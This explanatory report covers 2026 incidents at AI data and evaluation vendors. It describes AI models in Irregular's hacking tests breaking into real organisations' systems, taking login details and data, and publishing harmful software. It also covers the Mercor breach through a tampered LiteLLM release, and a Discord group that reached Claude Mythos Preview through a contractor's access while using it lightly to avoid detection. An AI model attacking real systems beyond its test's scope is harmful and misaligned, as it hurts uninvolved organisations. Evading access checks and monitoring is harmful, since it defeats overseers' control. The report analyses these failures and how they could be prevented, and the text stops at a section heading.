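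Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals to write and grade training data, and also evaluates models. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A breach of Mercor could therefore expose information about four competitors at once.

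### How the attack reached Mercor

Most companies build their software partly from components that people outside the company maintain and publish for free. Their computers download these components automatically, often in the newest version. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component and waits for companies to install it.

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many AI companies' models through a single interface, and developers download it about 97 million times a month. A group called TeamPCP first tampered with Trivy, a tool that companies use to scan their software for security flaws, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login credentials. In late March the group used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched each computer they were installed on for passwords, access tokens and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

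The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM would average roughly 90,000 downloads in that time, though many would have been of older, clean versions. Removing the malicious versions did not cancel the credentials they had already sent out, so an affected company had to replace every secret the infected computer could read before the thieves used it.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that nobody had explained how Lapsus$ got the data. Security researchers believed that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have given Lapsus$ credentials that LiteLLM had collected from Mercor.

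Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The EU's cybersecurity team traced a breach at the European Commission to the same campaign, so being a victim does not prove that a company was unusually careless. But if the attackers' claims are true, Mercor still has to explain why stolen credentials gave access to so much of its data.

An AI developer could hardly have spotted the weak point in advance, because it would have had to ask which components Mercor used and then which tools the maintainers of those components used. Vendors can protect themselves more easily. Waiting a day before installing any new version would have protected Mercor, though this would also delay urgent security fixes. A vendor can also give each computer only the credentials it needs, which limits the damage when a bad component gets through.

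Nolan compares the attack to one in 2023, when a gang exploited a flaw in the file-transfer tool MOVEit. That attack breached hundreds of organisations and affected nearly 100 million people, and the extortion attempts went on for months.

### What the thieves took

Mercor has confirmed very little. It told Nolan that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work, but it did not answer her questions about Lapsus$'s claims. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some real data, but they don't show how much.

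The Next Web gave the fullest breakdown. It drew on both court filings and the hackers' claims without separating the two.

| Reported loss | Standing |
|---|---|
| An intrusion through LiteLLM | Mercor confirmed it |
| About 4 terabytes in total | Attackers' claim |
| 939 gigabytes of source code | Attackers' claim or court filings |
| A 211-gigabyte user database | Attackers' claim or court filings |
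| About 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Attackers' claim or court filings |
| Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| Clients' datasets and project details | Unconfirmed reports |

The Next Web also wrote that Mercor had found that about four terabytes were exposed. This is probably a mistake, because two days later TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated that figure.

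The court filings add only limited support. The first lawsuit came on 1 April, two days after Lapsus$ made its claim, and the plaintiff's lawyers had probably not seen Mercor's systems by then. They may have taken some of the figures from the attackers.

It is even less clear what the thieves learned about AI companies' projects. Wired reported that the breach might have exposed how Mercor's clients select data, instruct labellers and plan training. Those details could help a competitor more than a finished dataset, because the competitor could use them to make new datasets. But Kannegieter pointed out in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that outsiders did not know whether the stolen files held much of this or mostly information about the contractors. In April, people reportedly used details from the breach to help find an unreleased Anthropic model, so some information useful to outsiders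 seems to have got out.

The thieves allegedly offered the data for $1 million to any number of buyers. Kannegieter considers this a bargain, since Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce such data. The price could also be low because the thieves had little of the AI companies' work or could not convince buyers that they had it. No buyer is publicly known.

### The clients' response

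Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, according to Wired, and made no public comment. OpenAI continued its projects but began checking whether the thieves had obtained its proprietary training data. The Next Web mentions an investigation at Anthropic in its introduction but later reports only that the company had not commented. Google was reportedly assessing the damage too.

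A pause stops a client from sending more files until the client knows whether the vendor is safe, though it can't recover files already stolen. Pausing may also have been easier for Meta than for the others, because Meta owns 49% of Scale and could send work there.

The breach did not stop Mercor's growth. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build AI models, so they remained Mercor's main customers. Its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer developers such as Thinking Machines Lab.

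Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by July. In November, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) still listed Meta's pause among Mercor's troubles, and there has been no report since that the work has resumed. Investors seem to have been largely unconcerned. Over the summer, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October.

Scale lost several clients in 2025 over Meta's stake, while only one client is known to have stopped working with Mercor after the theft. Developers may think that thieves could strike any vendor, whereas a competitor's stake is a lasting conflict of interest. Demand for training data may also have grown so fast in 2026 that clients could not do without Mercor. In either case, Mercor's experience gives other vendors little commercial reason to spend more on security.

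### The contractors' lawsuits

The people who worked for Mercor may have lost the most, though they had no part in choosing its software. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed the first class action in federal court in California. She alleges that Mercor failed to protect its data and relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it well enough, exposing more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists at least seven class actions. According to the entry, the exposed data included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. The plaintiffs also argue that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws in how it collected, monitored and shared their information. Those claims could succeed even if Mercor's security was reasonable.

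The suits appear to be unresolved. Huxiu still mentioned them in November, and no settlement or judgment has been reported.

Much of the allegedly stolen material came from Mercor's efforts to vet and supervise its contractors. The company interviewed applicants on video, collected their identity documents and used software that recorded their screens. Better checks might have kept the spammers out of Scale's project for Google, but they also create records that thieves can sell.

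Mercor had reason to check its contractors. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reported that North Koreans had infiltrated the company and that the manager in charge of the Anthropic account had embezzled money. Mercor fired him, but interviews and screenshots of contractors would not have caught a dishonest manager.

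Once a vendor has confirmed someone's identity, it could record the result and delete its copy of the passport. Mercor probably can't delete Social Security numbers so quickly, because American companies need them to report contractors' pay to the tax authorities. It might also want to keep interview videos to confirm later that the person doing the work is the one it interviewed, which matters if impostors are trying to get in. It could still delete the videos when the person leaves, and until then keep them on a system that ordinary credentials can't open.

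The stolen videos and documents could also weaken other vendors' identity checks. Someone with a doctor's passport scan and a recording of the doctor's face and voice has much of what they need to impersonate that doctor when applying to another vendor.

Mercor has since looked for more sensitive data. In August, Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reported that Mercor was offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for the internal records of start-ups that had failed or been sold, including code, emails, Slack messages and material from video meetings. The former employees who wrote those messages did not expect a data company to store them, and another breach could expose the messages too.

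### One vendor, several rival clients

Competitors can also learn from each other through a shared vendor without any theft. A vendor that spends months helping one developer improve its model at legal work learns what makes a good legal task, how to grade the answers and which lawyers are good at writing them. It will probably use that knowledge when another developer asks for the same thing.

Giving one client's dataset or instructions to another would be plainly improper, and a leak in the same sense as the Mercor theft. Using general skill gained on an earlier project is ordinary business, because that skill is what clients pay an experienced vendor for. Other cases are harder to judge, such as reusing a grading method that the vendor developed on one client's project and at that client's expense.

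Clients care about a vendor's neutrality, as the departures from Scale showed. Buteau argues in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that neutrality has become part of what a vendor sells.

### US vendors and Chinese developers

The question became political in the second half of 2026, when reports showed that American vendors were also serving Chinese AI developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. The figure is uncertain because it comes from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

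On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with such work, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing. Its evidence was stronger for some companies than for others. ChinaTalk said it had reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and gets feedback on how well it did, and they are commonly used to train models by reinforcement learning.

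Mercor's chief executive said that Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of its revenue and denied that it helps them copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, from 4 December. At June's revenue pace, 1% would be $20 million a year, or about 4% of the Forbes estimate. Either other vendors do most of the business or the estimate is too high.

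The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI led the criticism of Mercor in that report. Both companies compete with Mercor and would gain if American developers dropped it. Based on the figures in TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation*, Micro1's 2025 revenue was about a ninth of Mercor's. The founders may be right, but their interest is a reason to look for better evidence than their word.

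Osawa reported in November that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia the following year and seek Chinese model developers as clients, citing two people who knew of the plan (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

### Has know-how actually passed between clients?

The best evidence that Chinese developers have benefited from vendors' work for American developers is that vendors appear to reuse that work. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter piece on the Forbes report, describes how vendors develop methods on projects for OpenAI or Anthropic and use them in standard packages sold to several buyers. ChinaTalk also found that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. If so, a Chinese developer that buys such a package gets some benefit from what the vendor learned from American developers, even if the package contains none of the American developers'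 files.

There is also some evidence that the purchases help. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Mercor reported that training a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists raised the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks from about 16% to 27%. This shows that a modest number of good tasks can improve a model a lot. The result is not evidence that Mercor sold tasks to Alibaba, since anyone can download Qwen's weights and train them further.

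None of this shows that a vendor gave one client's confidential material to another. SemiAnalysis was stating a belief, and even if it is right, Surge's own staff could have designed those environments without using any American developer's secrets. Chinese developers can also improve in other ways. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of training on large numbers of Claude's answers, which would pass on some of Claude's abilities without involving a vendor. China also has its own vendors, including UniPat, which was reportedly in talks in September for funding at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

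General know-how probably passes between rival clients, but there is no public proof that confidential files do. Outsiders would struggle to detect either. A developer that saw a competitor improve at the same kind of legal task could not tell whether the vendor had reused the developer's method or the competitor had come up with it independently.

Critics in the US want to restrict the trade. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, points out that no American rule covers it, although the government limits exports of advanced chips. He proposes that the Justice Department restrict custom data services for certain foreign developers but leave public datasets alone. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than restrictions on chatbots because each vendor has only a few large customers and many contractors who could report violations. According to *Forcing businesses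 to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary from People's Daily Online, Congressman Michael McCaul has warned vendors to choose between Chinese clients and US government contracts.

A ban would not stop theft or the passing of know-how between American rivals. Kannegieter suggests that government agencies instead give vendors threat intelligence and security testing, as the National Security Agency already does for defence contractors. That would address the weakness the Mercor attackers exploited, but it would spend public money to protect a company that investors may soon value at $20 billion.

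Developers can pay for exclusive use of the tasks they commission, ask that staff on their projects not work for a competitor at the same time, or split a sensitive project among vendors so that none sees all of it. Exclusivity matters most for tests, which lose their value if the vendor later sells similar tasks to another developer for training.

ChinaTalk also said that vendors could sell environments for hacking or biology, and that training in them might make a model more dangerous. It did not show that any of the reported sales were in those fields, and it cautioned that training on ordinary coding does not necessarily make a model good at cyberattacks.

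## Outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor, April 2026

Information stolen from Mercor reportedly helped a handful of hobbyists reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic thought too good at hacking to release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that the group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and so had permission to use them.

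### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human. In a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model for flaws in the evening and have working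 attack code by morning.

A list of software flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could allow the first use while blocking the second, so it did not plan a general release. It planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

In the meantime, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many news reports give the total as 40, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50. The partners could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, with up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in the code before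 attackers had a similar model.

Some US government bodies also had the model, including the National Security Agency and CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). CISA, the agency that protects the country's critical infrastructure, did not. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) contrasted CISA's lack of access with the Discord group's use of the model.

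Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and by June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Attackers would have found such a tool useful, though not everyone believed the warnings about it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

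### How the group reached it

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the Bloomberg story at length. The users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where people hunt for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search sites such as GitHub, where programmers store code, for details that AI companies have left exposed.

One member of the group had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, which gave them permission to use models and evaluation software. The group then guessed where Mythos Preview was online, based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. The Mercor breach had revealed that format, according to Bloomberg's source.

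The group got in by using the contractor's permission. The format in the stolen Mercor data told them where to look, but people who search for such details as a hobby might have worked it out anyway. The announcement on 7 April may also have helped by publishing the model's name. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* therefore overstates the role of the stolen data when it concludes that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was.

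AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group got in through a computer system for Anthropic's external vendors, so it does not seem to have gone through a Glasswing partner. Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the activity appeared to involve an outside development platform, not the service that Anthropic's customers use. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons but named Mercor, so the contractor was probably another company.

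Almost all of this comes from one anonymous person, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The story's wording implies that this person was the contractor's worker. If so, the source knew firsthand how the group got access, but also had a strong motive to present the group as harmless. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't show what they had done with it before.

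### When it began and how it came to light

The best-supported starting date for the access is 7 April. Bloomberg says it began on the day of the announcement, and Tech Brew and a Verge article quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) both name that date. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) says the group got in "just days after" the limited release, but later says they had used the model since its launch.

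Unlike other accounts, the commentary *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) dates the access to February, on the day of the model's debut. The model debuted in April. The group also reportedly used a clue from the theft at Mercor, which the thieves carried out through software that attackers tampered with in late March, so the group could not have had that clue in February.

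Glasswing partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so it was already online in March and an earlier guess was possible. Nobody has reported one, and Anthropic has not given its own date.

The access lasted at least two weeks, from 7 April until Bloomberg's story on the 21st. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on the 23rd that the group still had access, but he was relaying Bloomberg's report and may not have known what had happened since. Anthropic presumably closed the route after learning of it, though it has not said when.

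Anthropic seems to have learned of the outsiders' access from a journalist. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, argues that Anthropic should have been watching more closely, because it can log the use of its models and had intended this one for only a limited group. He adds that because a reporter discovered the access, it is fair to ask whether there were other cases. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told him that the failure was "entirely imaginable". Mercor had confirmed its own breach a week before the launch, so Anthropic had time to ask what the stolen files revealed about its systems.

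The group's source said they gave the model tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. Anthropic charges Glasswing partners $125 per million tokens of output once their free credits run out (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), so a website of 20,000 tokens would cost $2.50. No spending alarm would pick that out beside companies scanning entire codebases, and the thieves in the METR case escaped notice for weeks with far heavier use.

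Checking who made the requests would have worked better than checking their content or volume. Any request to Mythos Preview from an account with no reason to use it was suspicious, even one to build a website.

### What the group did with the model

The source said the group had run no cybersecurity prompts and wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc with them. This is plausible, since people planning attacks don't usually give a demonstration to a reporter. But if the group avoided hacking partly for fear of detection, Anthropic's monitoring may have discouraged the dangerous use without detecting the group's access.

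A malicious group could have done serious damage in two weeks, since Anthropic needed only a few weeks to find thousands of flaws with the model. Pia Hüsch of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told Hart that many other actors would want a model like this, some of them wealthy.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, China already had. He offered no evidence beyond that inference. The group had an insider and made a lucky guess. A foreign intelligence service could get in the same way, but nobody has shown that one did.

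Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved Mythos-class models or the related Fable models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. The lack of other cases is only mildly reassuring, because the report covers a selection of the cases Anthropic caught, and the company does not appear to have caught the Discord group by itself.

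The source also claimed that the group could use a "slew" of other unreleased Anthropic models. No one has confirmed this. If it is true, the weakness was not specific to Mythos Preview and may have existed before 7 April.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment, and had found no sign that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports a similar statement from a spokesperson, who added that a small number of vendors help the company develop its models.

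The statement does not quite confirm that outsiders used the model. Its assurance is also narrower than it may sound, because the concern was that people outside the approved list could use Mythos Preview, which they could do without touching any other Anthropic system. Nothing suggests that they obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the access by refusing further requests, as with Sora.

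Anthropic has published no findings from the investigation, and the vendor's name is not public. In June the company extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and said that each would first have to meet its security requirements. The announcement does not mention the Discord group, and the requirements would not have stopped the group unless they also applied to the vendors that help Anthropic build and evaluate models. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three tiers of access for security professionals, who can now apply to use later Mythos models.

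The timing was also bad for Anthropic because it was suing the US Department of Defense for labelling it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic's case rested partly on how carefully it controlled access to its best models.

### A dishonest insider or a missing check

The incident can be seen mainly as a breach of trust. Someone with valid access to Anthropic's models let friends from a chat group use that access, which the contract presumably forbade. Vetting might not have helped, because a keen interest in unreleased models could look like a qualification for testing them. As with the Sora artists, tying access to one person and one computer would help more, as would telling workers that Anthropic logs each request. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, also recommends giving contractors access only for as long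 as a task requires and regularly auditing what they can reach.

The other reading is that the software was at fault. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told Underhill that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". A system that serves several models has to check that an account is genuine and then that it may use the requested model. If Fry is right, the vendor's environment skipped the second check, or someone had given every evaluator permission to use every model. The remedy is to keep a list of permitted accounts for each model and refuse all others, however they found the address.

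The group had to guess, which supports this second reading, because a worker whom Anthropic had assigned to test Mythos Preview would have received instructions for reaching it. The claimed access to other unreleased models also supports it, though less strongly, since a contractor who evaluates models before launch may have been entitled to use some of them. The worker's permission may still have covered Mythos Preview without anyone having mentioned it. Anthropic's logs and settings would probably show which reading is correct, but they are not public.

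The incident probably would not have happened without both failures, and the missing check was the easier one to fix. With a proper list, the worker could have shared an account with the whole forum without giving anyone Mythos Preview. But a list doesn't prevent leaks by people who belong on it. Lindner thought that thousands of employees at the Glasswing companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". That risk is real, though the Discord route was not an example of it. Personal accounts and close logging matter more than a list for those employees.

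Underhill's list of precautions includes using locations that outsiders can't predict. This would have kept the group from guessing the address, but every legitimate user has to know it, and a breach at any vendor that stores it can reveal it. Unpredictable locations are worth using only in addition to a permission check.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic or the vendor should have checked who was using the model. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's. If all of the vendor's workers shared one connection to Anthropic, Anthropic would have seen the vendor's requests without knowing who sent each one. Anthropic could still have refused the vendor any access to Mythos Preview if no one there needed it. But if some of the vendor's staff were testing the model legitimately, only the vendor could have told them apart from the others.

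### Anthropic's own leaks in March

Anthropic itself had already exposed information about Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that in late March the company left close to 3,000 files open to the public in a system that held material for its website. The files included a draft blog post about a powerful new model with unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The post gave both of the model's internal names, Mythos and Capybara.

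Days later, Anthropic accidentally included about 500,000 lines of source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed.

The draft post did much less harm than the Discord group could have done. It revealed a finding about the model a week or two before Anthropic planned to publish it, but it gave nobody access to the model. It also alerted people who hunt for unreleased models that there was one worth finding. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing for Mythos was "effectively a challenge" to outsiders, and the leaked draft had much the same message. No reports indicate that the Discord group used the draft, but the group very likely saw the news, since its bots look for this kind of file.

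Neither checking each account's permission for each model nor doing all evaluation in-house would have prevented the two March leaks, since both began when Anthropic's own staff put something in the wrong place. In-house evaluation would, however, have kept the contractor's worker away from Anthropic's models.

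## Irregular's misconfigured tests for four AI companies, 2026

Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. All four had used the evaluation vendor Irregular, and the break-ins came from a fault that left its tests connected to the internet. Confidentiality shaped the case, even though nobody shared a model or stole a file, because Irregular had four competing clients to protect and the public heard about their common problem one company at a time.

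### How Irregular tests a model

Before launching a model, a developer wants to know how much it would help an attacker. Irregular tests this by building simulated company networks and giving the model a goal inside them, such as reaching a protected database. Testing usually takes at least thousands of simulations, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. These cover the model due for release and at least one other for comparison, and Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to finish.

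Developers lower the safeguards for these tests. The Claude models that Irregular tested ran without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. They still had their ordinary safety training, so they were not helpful-only models.

Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a simulated machine. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the Claude runs that went wrong each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run takes up almost half of a 72-hour job, which leaves little time to read what the model did before the client wants the results. With thousands of runs, nobody could read them all anyway.

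### An open connection and a real name

In one test, Irregular assessed whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business or website, but the check missed that this one matched a little-known real site.

The instructions gave the model the target's name and the internal addresses of the simulated version. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real site. The models had been told they had no internet access, so a model that found a live website with the right name had some reason to think it was part of the exercise. Some got in and reached the real site's production database.

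Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this case and two others. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the site with the matching name in four separate runs, collecting login details and accessing several hundred rows of real data. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, and the model got into a security company through one of them. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

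Irregular wrote that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario", which doesn't fit Anthropic's account. Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the matching name played a part in only one. All three involved the open connection, so switching off only the scenario with the matching name would not have been enough. The open connection was the more serious of the two mistakes, since a test that is really offline can use any name without harm.

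It is still unclear why the connection was open. Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in one part of its post and to a "misconfiguration" in another. The first suggests that Irregular thought internet access was acceptable while Anthropic thought there was none, and the second suggests a wrong setting. Irregular says it provided the access unintentionally, and Anthropic says neither company knew about it. But Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and says one lesson is to communicate more clearly with clients about each test's setup.

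If the companies misunderstood each other, a written description of each test that both approve would prevent a repeat. If a setting was wrong, trying to reach the internet from inside the test before it starts would reveal the error. Both precautions take little effort, and apparently neither company had checked for internet access this way.

### How often it happened, and whose data was lost

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which is compatible with Irregular's figure. However, Anthropic's total probably includes tests by other vendors and by Anthropic itself.

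A rate that low is less reassuring for a company that runs thousands of simulations before every launch. If the true rate were close to Irregular's ceiling and a launch took 5,000 simulations, a model would attack a real system at about every second launch. The rate also counts only runs in which a model attacked an outside system. Nobody has published how many tests had an internet connection they should not have had.

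Irregular also says it has "no evidence" that anyone breached the systems or leaked the data of its customers, the AI companies. The website owners, who had never heard of the tests, did lose data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI reported that Irregular had found no impact beyond the affected site's own data, which is a small loss for OpenAI but possibly a larger one for the site.

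Transcripts of such a test can become sensitive too, because they may show whatever the model took. Anthropic released one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular now recommends that companies agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. This seems wise, since several parties need to read them and each copy could expose the victim again.

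### Who knew, and who told the public

The fault came to light because of an unrelated incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its tests and got into Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July Anthropic started checking its past tests and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By 24 July it had found its three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the affected organisations.

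Irregular learned of the incidents in its own test environment from a client. It passed the news on quickly, and OpenAI had the news by 29 July. Constantin reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July. These would include Meta and Google, though no exact date is public for either.

| Organisation | When it knew | When it spoke publicly | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | Three incidents, with Irregular named |
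| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | A break-in at a real site whose name matched the test's target |
| Meta | Probably late July, from Irregular | 5 or 6 August | A short statement confirming a press report |
| Irregular | 27 July, from Anthropic | A Friday in August | Its own account, naming no client |
| Google | Probably late July, from Irregular | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies in May |

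Sources differ on the date of Meta's disclosure. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates it to 5 August in a letter questioning Meta's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that The Information broke the story on Thursday, 6 August, and that Meta then confirmed it.

Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relied on unnamed sources. One of them said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. The statement did not mention any changes to the other company's systems. Huo (2026), a radio reporter, called it "very brief and vague". According to Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited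 Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts of the misconfigured tests, with dates and causes, while Meta and Google confirmed theirs through the press. Meta's statement followed a leak to a journalist, though the company might have come forward anyway.

### What a vendor with four clients can say

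Irregular's contracts with its clients are not public. Vendors that test unreleased models normally have to keep confidential which models they have and what the models did, and Irregular acted as though it had that duty. It let each developer decide when to disclose its own part of the story, and its post referred only to "customers" even after three of them had spoken publicly.

Near the top of that post, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Further down, it said the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second statement was accurate, since Google confirmed its own case about a month later. Anyone who read only the first could have concluded in August that the list of affected companies was complete.

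Irregular may have used "relevant" to mean only the clients affected by the test with the matching name. Or Google may still have been checking its records, leaving Irregular unsure whether to count it. The least flattering explanation is that Irregular knew Google was affected and chose words that would not point to it. If so, its duty to one client led it to mislead everyone else, when it could have declined to say how many clients were affected. Even that might have led people to guess which ones, since few companies build models at this level.

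The staggered announcements made one shared fault look like a series of separate failures, and for weeks the news was of one AI company after another losing control of a model. Constantin argues that a single faulty test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four separate failures would have been evidence of what models can now do. Other companies that use outside testers could have recognized the supplier problem sooner if Irregular had been able to describe the shared fault at the start.

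Irregular says that models belonging to a few of its clients targeted the site with the matching name. The site's owner needs the date of every intrusion to check for damage, but if only one developer got in touch, the owner might think there had been only one intrusion. Irregular and OpenAI both say that affected parties were told, but neither says whether this owner got a single complete list, which only Irregular was in a position to write.

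A developer needs time to read its own transcripts, and the owner of a vulnerable site needs a chance to repair it before publicity attracts other attackers. Anthropic published within a week of finding the incidents, before it had reached one of the three organisations, and later had to correct its account. These reasons would justify a delay of two or three weeks, but a delay of seven weeks is harder to explain.

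Developers could shorten the gap by letting a vendor publish, after a fixed number of days, a description of any fault that affects several clients. The description would give the number of clients but not their names, so it would reveal little about the developers, and none of them could delay the warning for everyone. The vendor would also not need a client's permission to admit its own mistake, which a small company may be reluctant to request from one of its largest clients.

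In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which asks organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly after an incident. It also defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without causing one. An open connection that no model had yet misused would seem to qualify. The guidance is voluntary, so a confidentiality clause would presumably still bind a vendor that wanted to follow it.

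### Anthropic's search through its records

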